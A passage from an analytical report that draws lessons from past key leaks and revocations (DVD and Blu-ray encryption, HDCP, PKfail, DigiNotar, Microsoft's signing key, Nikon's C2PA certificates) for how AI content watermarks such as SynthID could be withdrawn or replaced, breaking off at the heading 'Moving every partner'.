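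### Scrambled discs and encrypted cables

DVDs went on sale in 1996 with the Content Scramble System (CSS), which scrambled films so that only licensed players could show them. The licensor gave manufacturers player keys from a set of about 400. Each disc stored about 400 copies of its own disc key, each encrypted with a different player key, so any licensed player could decrypt one copy and unscramble the film.

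In October 1999 a small group that included a Norwegian teenager, Jon Lech Johansen, released DeCSS, a free program that unscrambled DVDs. The group had obtained a player key from Xing Technology's software player, which hid it poorly. The licensor could have made new discs that Xing's key couldn't unlock, and only Xing's customers would have needed a new key. But within weeks other people showed that the cipher, which used only 40-bit keys, was weak enough for outsiders to work out the remaining player keys too. Blocking all of those keys would have stopped every existing DVD player from playing new films.

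New discs had to work in old players, so the licensor could not change CSS, the system that scrambles DVDs. The licensor and the film studios went to court instead. In August 2000 a New York judge barred the hacker magazine *2600* from distributing DeCSS, a program that unscrambles the discs, but copies remained easy to find. Shops still sell DVDs scrambled with CSS, 27 years after DeCSS appeared.

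High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) protects video at a later step, on the cable between a player and a television. Intel created it and licenses it through a subsidiary, Digital Content Protection LLC (DCP). In Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak*, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten explains that DCP holds a single secret master key, which it uses to calculate a private key for each device. The manufacturer builds that key into the device along with a matching public key.

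When a player is connected to a television, the two devices exchange public keys, and each combines the other's public key with its own private key. Both arrive at the same number, which the player uses to encrypt the film it sends over the cable. A device with an invented private key gets a different number and can't read the film, so a working connection shows that both devices have a licence.

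In September 2010, someone anonymously posted the master key on a public website. Three days later, Intel confirmed that the key could be used to generate working device keys. According to CBS News' *Intel*, the company did not know who had posted the key or how they had obtained it. Felten concluded that the leak destroyed both protections, because an eavesdropper could now decrypt a connection and an unlicensed manufacturer could make devices that passed as licensed.

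HDCP can revoke individual devices. DCP can put a device's public key on a list of banned keys, which new discs carry to players. This works if one television's private key leaks, but not against someone with the master key, who can give a banned device a new identity at any time.

DCP could have guarded its own copy of the master key perfectly and still lost the secret, because every device on sale contained some information about it. Felten notes that a 2001 paper by Crosby and colleagues had already explained how to reconstruct the master key from a modest number of device keys. A watermark supplier that derived its customers' keys from one master would face the same danger unless it used a one-way method, such as a hash function, so that no number of customers' keys would reveal the master.

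Manufacturers couldn't fix existing devices with a software update because chips carry out HDCP's encryption, as CIO's *4K content protection will frustrate consumers more than pirates* points out. Intel relied on copyright law and the cost of making an unlicensed chip for protection. Schneier (2010), in *Master HDCP Key Cracked*, contrasts HDCP with CSS, which anyone could defeat with a free program. After the HDCP leak, the likelier threat was a black market in hardware.

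DCP had also published a second version, HDCP 2, which uses standard public ciphers instead of Intel's own. AVNetwork's *8 Things To Know About HDCP 2* describes it as a complete rewrite that can't communicate with the first version. Chip makers solved this by putting both versions on the same chip. Film studios then required HDCP 2 for 4K films, so a viewer with one old switch between a new player and a new television could get a black screen. Some players instead sent a lower-resolution picture using the old version.

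DCP LLC still offers keys for the first version of HDCP. Its *FAQs* list a million of them for $15,000, and it raised its fees for these keys in March 2024, more than 13 years after the leak. In *Content Protection for Digital Display Interfaces*, written before the leak, DCP's president, Stephen Balogh, counted over a billion HDMI sockets with HDCP. He later put the total for all versions at more than 500 companies and 11 billion keys.

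Felten had predicted this. He saw HDCP mainly as a tool for shaping the electronics market, and manufacturers needed the licence whether or not the encryption was secure. AI companies also have a reason to mark content even if the mark is insecure, because European law requires marking. A company might therefore keep a broken watermark in service for years, as manufacturers kept HDCP. Television owners lose nothing when HDCP is broken, but a newsroom that trusts a broken watermark can publish a falsehood.

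### Revoking one player at a time

Studios and technology companies designed the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which has protected Blu-ray discs since 2006, on the assumption that some players' keys would leak. If a player's keys leak, the licensor can stop that player from decrypting any future discs without affecting other players.

To let the licensor shut out a single player, a disc could carry a locked copy of its disc key for every player, as on a DVD. But a disc can't hold a billion copies, so AACS gives players overlapping sets of keys instead. Suppose there are only eight players, numbered 1 to 8. The licensor creates 15 keys: one for all eight players, one for each half (1–4 and 5–8), one for each pair (1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8) and one for each player. Each player stores the four keys that cover it. Until someone leaks a key, a disc needs only one locked copy of its disc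 key, which all eight players can open with the key they share.

Suppose player 3's keys appear on the internet. The licensor stops using all four keys. New discs carry three locked copies: one for players 1 and 2, one for player 4, and one for players 5 to 8. Every player except player 3 can open one of them. In a system of a billion players, shutting out the first one takes about 30 copies. AACS uses a more efficient version, in which each player stores a few hundred keys and a disc needs at most about two locked copies for each revoked player, however many players exist.

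This design went into use almost at once. In February 2007, less than a year after the first discs went on sale, members of an online forum published a key that opened every disc released up to then. Software players for personal computers were again the weak point. The licensor demanded that websites remove the key, and on 1 May users of the news site Digg responded by posting it so often that Digg gave up deleting it.

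Revocation went as planned. In April the licensor announced that it had revoked the keys of the affected programs, and their makers issued updates with new keys. People who didn't install the update couldn't play new discs, while owners of ordinary players weren't affected. The first discs to exclude the old keys went on sale in late May, but a key that opened them was public by the end of the month.

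AACS let its licensor revoke compromised players, but films already sold stayed permanently exposed because nobody could rewrite the discs in people's homes. Each round of revocation protected new releases only until someone found the next key, and one decrypted copy of a film could supply everyone who wanted to download it. The licensor also had to know which player to revoke. When pirates published keys to individual films instead of a player's own keys, they left few clues about which player had been compromised.

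A leaked watermark key is easier to trace when each AI company has its own, because the key that detects a forged watermark is the one that leaked. If all the companies share one key, a forgery doesn't show which company leaked the key.

AACS writes its exclusions into new discs and can't change old ones, but the operator of a watermark detector can stop accepting a key, and the change applies immediately to every picture anyone checks, old or new. The detector would then also reject the marks on genuine pictures that used that key. Revoking a key doesn't help when someone removes a watermark, because a picture without a mark has no key to reject.

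### A test key in finished computers

The fourth case involves Secure Boot, a feature of personal computers that checks signatures on the software that loads at startup, before Windows or Linux. The Platform Key is at the top of its chain of keys. Each manufacturer should create its own Platform Key, put the public half in its computers and lock away the private half. The leaked secret was a private half, which the products did not contain.

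American Megatrends International (AMI) supplies startup software, or firmware, to many computer manufacturers. It included a Platform Key for testing, with a certificate labeled "DO NOT TRUST". Manufacturers were supposed to replace the key, but many didn't, so computers from rival companies shipped with the same one. Anyone with the private half of that key could approve malicious startup software on all of them.

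The private half of the key was on the code-sharing site GitHub from January to June 2023, in source code from the hardware manufacturer AAeon, protected only by a four-character password. The security company Binarly noticed the problem in 2024 while building a tool to check firmware. In April it informed CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of security flaws, and in July, 18 months after the leak, it published its findings under the name PKfail.

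Binarly's *PKfail* (2024) reports that more than 10 per cent of the firmware files in its collection used an untrusted test key, the earliest from May 2012 and the latest from June 2024. The list of affected devices had almost 900 entries. Binarly found 22 different test keys. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) reports that one of them was in 483 products from Acer, Dell, Gigabyte, Intel, Lenovo and Supermicro.

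A manufacturer can replace a Platform Key, but each owner then has to install the new firmware. Microsoft and its partners also released a tool for replacing the key directly. Companies responded unevenly, according to CERT/CC's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024). Supermicro had fixed the problem, Intel replied that it no longer supported the affected products, and AMI said it provided the test keys only for development. In January 2025 the note still listed the status of nine of the 15 companies as unknown. New products improved faster, and by October 2025 Matrosov and Pagani found almost no affected firmware among that year's releases.

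Some leaked firmware keys can't be replaced. Intel's Boot Guard, which checks the firmware, relies on a value that the manufacturer burns permanently into the computer's hardware. Several manufacturers' private Boot Guard keys leaked in 2022 and 2023, and Binarly was still finding the same keys in firmware released in 2025.

The test keys had an obvious label, but no software checked it. HDCP's designers handled this better. Their specification includes sample keys for testing devices, but a product with sample keys can't connect to one with real keys, so a manufacturer that forgets to replace them finds out before customers do. Sample code for watermarks carries the same risk as AMI's test key. If a company copied a sample key into its live service, its marks would look normal and its detector would work, but anyone else could use the same key to make marks that the detector accepts. The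 detector could prevent this by refusing every published sample key.

PKfail also shows the drawback of using separate keys instead of a shared one. Matrosov and Pagani counted 178 different Platform Keys in Lenovo's firmware from 2021 to 2025 and seven in Acer's. A company with many keys has more secrets to store, guard and track, but it doesn't have to update most of its products when one leaks.

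The time to exposure and the scope for repair differed widely.

| System | Source of the leak | From first use to exposure | What makers could replace | What stayed exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSS | A software player | 3 years | Nothing, in practice | All discs |
| HDCP 1 | Unknown | About 10 years | Only new equipment, with HDCP 2 | Every connection that still uses HDCP 1 |
| AACS | Software players | Less than a year | Keys of the affected programs | Discs already sold |
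| PKfail test keys | Source code on a public site | Nearly 11 years | The Platform Key, one computer at a time | Computers whose owners don't update |

### Which watermarks are closest to a disc player

The history of CSS and HDCP is poor evidence about how soon a secret kept on an AI company's servers will leak. A disc player has to contain its secret because it must unscramble films on its own, and its owner can take it apart and study it for as long as they like. An AI company that marks pictures or text on its own servers gives outsiders only the finished result. To copy its key or encoder, an attacker has to break into the company or get help from an employee. After a leak, the company can install a replacement on its servers without waiting for millions of customers to update their devices.

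The DVD case is better evidence about downloadable models than about private services. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer has the marking software and any key it uses, and can switch the marking off. DVD players were better protected, because their manufacturers had signed licences requiring them to hide the keys. A company that released an open model with the same key as its private service would in effect be publishing the service's key.

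A business partner that applies watermarks, such as a cloud provider that runs Claude or a company that marks pictures with Google's encoder, may hold a copy of the secret. But it keeps the copy in a data centre and has a contract and a reputation to protect. These partners resemble the manufacturers that licensed HDCP, the copy protection built into televisions, more than the people who bought the televisions.

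#### Apple's phones

Apple's use of SynthID is probably the closest match to the player among the large companies. The marking starts with version 27.2 of Apple's operating systems, and KBY Technologies' *iOS 27.2 Invisible AI Watermark in Photos* gives Apple's list of five tools that add it. Image Playground and Image Wand create pictures. Clean Up, Extend and Spatial Reframing alter existing ones, so a holiday photograph gets the mark if its owner uses Clean Up to remove a stranger from the background.

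Where a picture is marked matters more than which tool marks it. Apple (2026) announced in June that the new model behind Image Playground runs on Private Cloud Compute, its system of servers for AI tasks too large for a phone. The server can mark those pictures before sending them out. Some of this computing now takes place in Google's data centres, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*.

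For photo editing, however, Clean Up lets people choose between a fast version that runs on the device and a more powerful one on Apple's servers, according to TechTrends KE's *Apple Adopts SynthID to Label AI-Generated Photos in iOS 27* (2026). The same article quotes John McCormack, who runs Apple's camera and photo software, as saying that anything generative from Apple will carry the mark. If that includes the fast version of Clean Up, the phone probably contains a SynthID encoder, because sending the edited picture to a server for marking would defeat much of the purpose of editing on the phone. Apple has not confirmed this.

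Apple may have put an encoder into every iPhone from the 15 Pro onwards that runs the new software, as well as many iPads and Macs, but this is not public. A leak from one of these devices could harm other companies if Apple's encoder is the same network that Google's other partners use, which is also not public. If Apple has its own version, the damage might stop at pictures from Apple's tools.

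Apple has two advantages over the makers of DVD players. First, the iPhone apparently has no detector. WinFuture's *iOS-Fotos* (2026) notes that the phone has no function for reading the mark, and Apple sends people to Google's public site instead. This fits the suggestion by Gowal and colleagues that a supplier might give customers only the encoder. Second, Apple can replace the encoder with a software update, which HDCP's licensees could not do for televisions. Phones whose owners don't update would keep the old encoder, and pictures already marked would keep the old mark.

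Apple Reference Image, a related feature meant to prove that a photograph is real, may put another kind of secret in the phone. It uses data tied to the iPhone's camera, according to 9to5Mac, which found the feature in test software. According to 凤凰网's *肉眼不可见* (2026), a Chinese news report, Apple has announced it for the iPhone 18 Pro, whose main camera marks the picture data as it takes the photograph. Someone who extracted a secret from this system might be able to pass off a fake as an original. If each phone has its own key, Apple could reject a leaked one, as AACS does with players, without affecting photographs from other phones, but if all the phones share one key, a single leak would cast doubt on every photograph the feature had certified.

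## When a trusted key holder failed

A watermark key kept on an AI company's own servers is harder to steal than one stored in a disc player, but everyone else has to trust the company to protect it. Other industries have relied on a few trusted key holders for decades. Some of those key holders failed, and the damage depended largely on how soon somebody noticed and who had the power to revoke trust in them.

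### How certificates and revocation work

Suppose a newspaper wants readers to be able to check the signed labels on its photographs.

1. The newspaper generates a private key for signing and a matching public key for checking.
2. It sends the public key to a certificate authority, a company that verifies who its applicants are. The authority issues a certificate, a short file containing the newspaper's name, its public key, a serial number and an expiry date. The authority signs this file with its own private key.
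3. The newspaper signs each photograph and attaches the certificate.
4. A reader's checking program uses the newspaper's public key to check the photograph's signature, and the authority's public key to check the certificate.
5. The program looks for the authority on its trust list. If the authority is there and the dates are in order, the program reports a trusted signature.

The trust list can be short because it names authorities rather than individual newspapers. A program that trusts an authority also trusts everyone the authority certifies, so anyone who gains control of the authority's key can issue a certificate in any name.

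If the newspaper loses control of its private key, the authority can revoke the certificate. It either publishes the certificate's serial number on a list or runs an online service that returns a status of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". Revocation doesn't change the certificate or the photographs, so the signatures still match, and it has an effect only if the checking program looks up the certificate's status.

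Revoking a certificate could also invalidate the signatures on the newspaper's older, honest photographs. Time-stamps prevent this. When the newspaper signs a photograph, its software can send a hash of the data to an independent time-stamping service, which returns a signed record of the time. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that Adobe and others founded to promote signed labels, a program can then confirm that the newspaper signed the photograph while the certificate was valid. If a thief stole the key on 10 May, the authority can reject signatures from that date on and still accept a photograph signed on 3 May. C2PA allows this kind of partial revocation, but somebody has to know when the key was stolen.

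Removing an authority from the trust list is more drastic, because it cuts off everyone the authority has certified. C2PA decides which authorities go on the list that all programs checking signed labels must recognise, though a company can add others for its own use. C2PA's conformance programme assesses authorities, signing products and checking programs. According to Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), participants in the first phase could simply declare that they met the rules, because audits would have delayed the launch.

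IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, keeps its own list of verified news publishers' certificates. It refuses any certificate that a supplier uses to sign for several organisations, because listing it would verify all of them at once.

### SecurID

SecurID tokens were small devices that employees used to log in to company networks remotely. Each contained a secret number, called the seed, and combined it with the time to calculate a new code, typically once a minute. The employer's server held a copy of the seed and did the same calculation, so a matching code was evidence that the person had the token.

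The manufacturer, RSA Security, announced on 17 March 2011 that it had detected an attack on its network. The attackers stole secret keys used to generate the tokens' codes, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). Tens of millions of people used the tokens, and none of their employers could have prevented the theft.

RSA did not tell the public what the intruders had taken. Its chairman, Art Coviello, assured customers that the stolen information did not enable a successful direct attack on them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA offers to replace compromised SecureID tokens*. ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* reports that on 2 June, 11 weeks after the announcement, RSA confirmed that attackers had used the information in an attack on the defence contractor Lockheed Martin. A few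 days earlier, *RSA Breach Fallout?* (2011), a post on a Columbia University computer science site, had criticised RSA's secrecy as a danger to the companies and agencies that relied on the tokens.

Each employer could stop accepting the tokens on its own server, but had to decide whether to do so without the facts. Only RSA could supply replacements. Lockheed replaced 45,000 tokens, according to Dark Reading's *RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed Hack*. *RSA Security offers to replace SecurID tokens* (2011) reports that Coviello told the Wall Street Journal RSA was ready to do the same for "virtually every customer we have". iTnews' *RSA offers to replace broken tokens* cites an estimate of up to 40 million tokens.

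The method was sound, so a token with a new seed was as safe as the old one had been before the theft. Old codes did not need to be dealt with, because each expired soon after it appeared. A watermark company whose key was stolen, however, would still have to deal with everything it had already marked.

### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that issued certificates for websites and for the Dutch government. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"* (Prins, 2011), an interim report by the security company Fox-IT, describes the break-in. The intruders left traces from 17 June to 22 July 2011. On 19 July a routine daily check found 128 false certificates, which DigiNotar revoked immediately. It found and revoked about 200 more by the end of the month.

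DigiNotar did not immediately report the attack to its customers or the authorities, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Fox-IT later counted 531 false certificates, in names including Google, Skype, the CIA and Britain's foreign intelligence service. The intruders had created one for Google's websites on 10 July, and DigiNotar had no record of it.

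Somebody used that certificate in Iran to pose as Google and could read the email of people who connected. From 4 August, browsers at about 300,000 internet addresses, more than 99 per cent of them in Iran, checked the certificate with DigiNotar's status service. Chrome had a built-in record of the authorities that Google used for its own sites, and it eventually showed a warning to a user in Iran, who posted about it on a Google forum. DigiNotar revoked the certificate on 29 August, 50 days after the intruders had made it.

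Until 1 September, DigiNotar's certificate status service had been no help because, by default, such a service returned "good" for any serial number the authority had not revoked, including numbers missing from its records. That day, DigiNotar changed the service to return "revoked" for every number not in its records. Revoking certificates one at a time works only when the authority has a complete record of what it has signed.

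Dark Reading's *Stolen Digital Certificates Compromised CIA, MI6, Tor* describes how Google, Microsoft and Mozilla took the unusual step of permanently blocking DigiNotar's certificates. The block stopped the false certificates, including any that nobody had found, but it also invalidated the genuine ones, whose owners had to buy replacements elsewhere. Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands for a week, at the Dutch government's request, to give public bodies time to switch. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September.

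DigiNotar ran separate authorities for different customers, including the Dutch bar association, a ministry and Renault Nissan's Dutch business. The servers were in a physically secure room, but separate keys did little to protect customers because all the servers belonged to one Windows network, and one administrator account with a weak password gave access to every one. Prins found that the intruders had misused six authorities and compromised the security of at least 23 others.

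### Microsoft's signing key

When someone logs in to Microsoft's online email service, Microsoft issues a signed pass that lets them open their mailbox without entering the password again. In May 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which the Board linked to the Chinese government, was forging these passes with a stolen Microsoft key.

Microsoft created the key in 2016 and intended to retire it in March 2021. Staff replaced such keys by hand, but stopped doing so in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. Nothing alerted Microsoft to the key's age. The key should also have worked only for personal accounts, but Microsoft's checking software failed to distinguish it from the keys for business accounts. The thieves could therefore open almost any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations.

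The US State Department discovered the intrusion on 15 June, about a month after it began. The department had bought a premium licence that included a log of each access to its mailboxes, and its staff had written an alert for unusual patterns. Microsoft then identified 21 other affected organisations and 503 affected personal accounts. The intruders had downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

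Only Microsoft could cancel the key. The Cyber Safety Review Board dates the cancellation to 24 June, two days before it says Microsoft discovered that the thieves were using the key, so one of the dates may be wrong. By 27 June Microsoft had also cleared its systems of passes made with the key. The thieves quickly turned to phishing, which suggested that the forged passes no longer worked. Genuine users whose passes stopped working only had to log in again, but nobody could recover the stolen emails.

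Some victims overlooked Microsoft's warnings or took them for spam. In September 2023 the company said the key had probably been stolen from a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when it fails. It soon realised that it had no evidence for this but did not correct the statement until March 2024. By then it had examined 46 theories without establishing how the thieves got the key. Microsoft suspects they took it during an earlier break-in, in 2021, in which case they may have had it for two years.

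One of the Board's suggestions, which some cloud companies follow, is to add private data to genuine passes, so that a forged pass without it triggers an alarm even if its signature is valid. The Board warns that a capable attacker could notice the extra data and copy it, so this method can detect a theft but not prevent one. An AI company could similarly look for pictures that carry a valid watermark but have no match in its own records.

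The Board also found that Microsoft's products used many different pieces of software to check passes, which made the repair slower and more complicated. It recommended that each cloud company use the same checking software throughout its services.

### Nikon's camera certificates

The closest precedent in provenance is a failure by the camera maker Nikon. On 27 August 2025 it released an update that let its Z6III camera sign photographs to the C2PA standard. Nikon aimed the service mainly at media organisations and creators whose work requires a high level of trust.

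Within days Adam Horshack, a photographer who owned the camera, found that it could sign pictures it had not taken. Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service the next day, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025). Horshack later got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane.

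The suspension stopped Nikon from issuing new certificates, but cameras that already had one could keep signing pictures until their owners connected them to Nikon's online service. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* reports Horshack's point that a corrected update would not be enough either, because false pictures signed before the update would still pass verification. In the second half of September, Nikon told registered users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued. It has not published how many.

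The revocation affected authentic photographs as much as false ones. Nikon told customers that the credentials on their pictures were no longer valid and "cannot be used as proof of provenance". A press photographer who had signed a picture of a protest in that period could no longer use the signature to prove the picture's origin.

Time-stamps could not show which of these photographs were authentic. The fault had been in the update since its release, so every signature was made while the camera was unreliable. Nikon probably couldn't identify the authentic photographs from its own records either, because a camera signs a photograph without sending it to the manufacturer.

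Revocation also failed to stop forgeries by default. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the available checking tools did not look up whether a certificate had been revoked unless the user changed a setting. They accepted both the genuine photographs and the flying pug by default, and rejected both when the check was on. Horshack asked the developers of one widely used tool to make the check standard, a change Nikon had no power to make.

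The heise online article *Lessons learnt from the C2PA debacle* argued that Nikon's faulty software had damaged the credibility of the whole C2PA label, although other manufacturers' certificates were still sound. Buchanan's *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (August 2026) reported that people can also fake signed camera images on Android phones. Neither Google nor C2PA appears to have responded publicly.

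#### Revoking one camera

A manufacturer can avoid Nikon's all-or-nothing choice if it can identify and reject individual cameras. *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026) describes how Apple designed the iPhone 18 Pro's Reference Image feature this way. Each camera sensor generates its own private key in the factory and never releases it. Apple also tests whether the raw data looks like the output of a real sensor. If pictures from one phone drift too far from what the hardware should produce, Apple can revoke everything from that sensor.

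Individual sensor keys limit the damage from one dishonest owner, but not from a failure at Apple. The phone sends the signed sensor data to Apple's servers, which check it, turn it into a viewable picture and add Apple's own signature. Apple signs every Reference Image with the same key, so anyone who stole that key could cast doubt on all of them. Apple could re-sign pictures whose original data survived. But the phone deletes that data 30 days after producing the finished picture unless the owner keeps it, so many people would have nothing to submit.

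### Noticing the failure and ending the trust

| Case | Time before anyone noticed | People affected | Who noticed | Who could end the trust | Effect on earlier signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecurID, 2011 | Unclear; RSA confirmed misuse 11 weeks after announcing the theft | Tens of millions of token users | RSA | Each employer, though only RSA could supply new tokens | None; codes expired quickly |
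| DigiNotar, 2011 | 32 days to the first discovery, 73 to the public alarm | About 300,000 internet addresses, and all DigiNotar's customers | DigiNotar, then a user in Iran | DigiNotar for single certificates, browser makers for all of them | Browsers rejected genuine certificates too |
| Microsoft, 2023 | About a month of misuse; the theft may date from 2021 | 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts | The US State Department | Microsoft | Old passes stopped working |
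| Nikon, 2025 | 8 days | Everyone with a certificate for one camera model | A photographer | Nikon, but only where checking tools looked up its decision | Genuine photographs lost their proof |

In three of the four cases, a report from a customer or user led to effective action. They could tell something was wrong from a browser warning, a record of access to mailboxes, or experiments with a camera. The owner of a genuine photograph that tests as AI-made would also have reason to complain, but could not easily tell a forged mark from an ordinary false positive.

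### An orderly retirement

Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days because attackers were already using its certificates. They took much longer to stop trusting Symantec, an American security company. By Google's count, Symantec had issued more than 30 per cent of the website certificates that were valid at the start of 2015. The company and its partners had repeatedly issued certificates without proper checks, though nobody had stolen Symantec's keys.

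Outsiders could see Symantec's improper certificates because of Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which certificate authorities record the certificates they issue. In 2015 Google found certificates for its own domains that Symantec had created for testing without permission. In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, found more improper certificates in the logs. Google's engineers came to doubt the checks behind at least 30,000 certificates, while Symantec put the number of improper ones at 127.

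Google proposed a gradual withdrawal in March 2017, and engineers from the browser makers, Symantec and other companies debated it on public mailing lists. An immediate ban would have produced warnings on a large share of the world's secure websites. The final plan for Chrome had three stages:

- **December 2017:** Chrome would accept new Symantec certificates only if they came from systems that another authority ran. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, which took over this work.
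- **April 2018:** Chrome stopped accepting certificates that Symantec had issued before June 2016, when Chrome began to require Symantec to log all its certificates publicly.
- **October 2018:** Chrome stopped accepting the rest of the certificates from Symantec's old systems.

The plan first removed the certificates that outsiders were least able to inspect, then the others. It exempted a few authorities that Google and Apple operated separately under Symantec's name, because Symantec did not control their keys. Mozilla followed a similar plan for Firefox but postponed the last stage from October to December 2018 because more than 1 per cent of the million most popular websites had not yet replaced their Symantec certificates.

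The process took 19 months, from Google's proposal to the final stage in Chrome. It worked because the evidence was public, a competitor could take over, and website owners had time to replace their certificates. It also required companies outside Symantec that could reject its certificates without its consent. Symantec resisted at first, but a certificate is nearly useless if Chrome rejects it.

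Google had its own interest, since it had announced in January 2017 that it was setting up a certificate authority. Other companies could challenge Google's case in the public debate, and Mozilla reached its own decision.

### Who could withdraw a watermark

Chrome and Firefox check certificates with public keys and need no secret, so Google and Mozilla could decide for themselves to stop accepting Symantec's. But checking a hidden watermark requires its owner's secrets, so the power to withdraw trust stays with the company whose watermark has failed.

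For images marked with SynthID, that company is Google. If forgery became easy, Google could change its public detector site to stop reporting marks as detected, or to reject one version of the mark. Google could act faster than Nikon, whose decision depended on other people's tools. But nobody outside Google could force the change, except perhaps a regulator or a court.

Google has less control over its signed labels than over its SynthID marks. Google runs the authorities that certify its Pixel phones, whose camera has the highest security rating in C2PA's programme, according to *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025). If those authorities failed, C2PA could remove them from its trust list, and checking programs that followed the list would stop accepting the phones' labels. SynthID marks have no equivalent list.

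Google's partners could each stop using the mark, which would protect their new pictures. OpenAI could also turn off its own checker. Neither step would affect pictures already in circulation or stop Google's site from reporting OpenAI's marks on them. Google's contracts with its partners might let OpenAI demand that the site stop reporting those marks, but the terms are not public.

Newsrooms and social networks can ignore the detector's results whenever they like, but each would have to decide for itself, as certificate authorities did with MD5, and the public would get different advice from different places. Browser makers could decide for most people because nearly everyone used one of a few browsers. Most people would check for SynthID with Google's own tools, including Chrome.

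European regulators have a stronger position. The AI Act requires marks to be effective, reliable and robust as far as is technically feasible. The authorities that enforce it could decide that a broken mark no longer qualifies, and companies would then have to adopt a better one. That decision could take months or years, and it would affect how companies mark new content more than what people are told about old pictures. The code of practice could even prolong reliance on the broken mark, because a replacement detector has to find the old marks too.

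Key holders' past conduct is a reason to be cautious about leaving the decision to the owner. RSA reassured its customers before it knew how the thieves would use what they had taken, DigiNotar kept quiet for weeks, and Microsoft left a wrong explanation in place for months. Nikon acted quickly, but a customer had already published the fault. Google has helped end trust in failed authorities but has never had to make the decision about its own mark.

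For text, each company could withdraw its own mark without affecting the others, but outsiders would find it harder to tell whether Anthropic or OpenAI should do so because access to their detectors is restricted.

The European code may allow for a role like that of a browser maker, because one of its options for linking the companies' detectors is a program that queries them all. An independent organisation running that program could stop querying a broken detector, or attach a warning to its answers, without the owner's consent. It would still need evidence that the mark had failed. Symantec's critics found such evidence in public logs, but watermarks have no such logs, so the organisation would depend on researchers' tests and on complaints from people whose genuine photographs the detector had reported as AI-made.

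## Replacing a broken scheme: steps, time and cost

Withdrawing a broken watermark protects people from wrong answers, but it leaves the owner without a mark for new content, which European law still requires. There is no public record of an AI company replacing a watermark because it was broken. The closest thing to a plan is Gowal and colleagues' account of how Google handles successive versions of SynthID. The European code of practice and the replacement of older ciphers provide some of the missing details.

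| Step | Who has to act | What decides how long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the break | The owner of the mark | Whether staff can reproduce the failure |
| Announce it | The owner | Willingness to admit a weakness before the repair is ready |
| Make a new key or encoder | The owner | Little for a key; training and testing for an encoder |
| Move every partner | The owner and each company that uses the mark | Where the encoder runs |
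| Run old and new detectors together | Everyone who checks content | How long old content stays in circulation |
| Settle the status of old content | The owner, then newsrooms, courts and platforms | Whether the break allows forgery or only removal |

### Confirming and announcing the break

A reported break may come from a fault in the detector, a leaked key or a weakness in the marking itself, and each needs a different repair. The scheme's owner has evidence that outsiders lack, because it can measure how many marks survive the reported treatment on its own pictures and compare the result with its ordinary tests. Google's developers looked for weaknesses by attacking their own system, and they added the attacks that mattered to a set of automated tests. With such tests, staff can also learn whether a new problem affects one version or all of them.

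The theft of a text key is harder to confirm. The thief's marks are identical to the company's, so the detector gives the same answer for both. The evidence has to come from other sources, such as traces of an intrusion or marked texts that the company's models could not have written.

Once the owner is sure the scheme is broken, people who rely on the detector need to know which version is affected, from what date, and whether the problem is removal or forgery. None of this reveals how to exploit the weakness. The cryptography warning of December 2026 left out the name of the affected algorithm, so outsiders had to guess what to replace. A watermark owner has less reason to be vague, because naming version 1 reveals little that would help an attacker.

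The owner can also add the warning to the detector's results without waiting for its partners. This is most urgent after a forgery break, when a positive result can discredit a genuine photograph. After a removal break, a few days' delay does less harm because careful users already gave little weight to a negative result.

### A new key or a new encoder

Changing a text watermark's key is simple. Staff generate new random numbers, copy them to every machine that runs the model, and add them to the detector. The language model and the published method don't change.

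Pictures are different because the mark depends on trained networks. In Google's system, the encoder determines the version, so Google needs strict version control for encoders, but it can keep updating detectors for both old and new pictures.

A new encoder also has to pass every test that the old one passed. For SynthID-O, the variant for partners, Gowal and colleagues collected 10,000 human ratings of 1,000 generated pictures, half for marked versions and half for unmarked ones, to find out whether the mark left visible flaws. They included ten obviously damaged pictures and discarded the ratings of anyone who recognised fewer than 70 per cent of them. They also tested how well the mark survives editing. Marking has to be fast because users are waiting for their pictures, and the developers aim to keep it to a single-digit percentage of the time it takes to generate one. Gowal and colleagues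 don't report how long the training or the tests took.

| Change | What the owner does | What it repairs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text key | Generates and distributes new random numbers | A stolen key, for new text | Weaknesses in the method; text already published |
| New payload key for pictures | Changes the secret used to compute valid payloads | Forged payloads made with a stolen payload key, for new pictures | Removal; weaknesses in the networks |
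| Updated detector | Retrains the detector or adjusts its cut-offs | Detector faults and some attacks, for old and new pictures | Marks that are too uniform or too easy to copy |
| New encoder | Trains, tests and installs new networks | Weaknesses in the old encoder, for new pictures | Pictures already marked; any weakness the new version inherits |

When a weakness is found in the method, replacing only the key would do more harm than good if people thought it fixed the problem. The company would have a second version to detect, and the same attack would work on it.

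### Moving every partner

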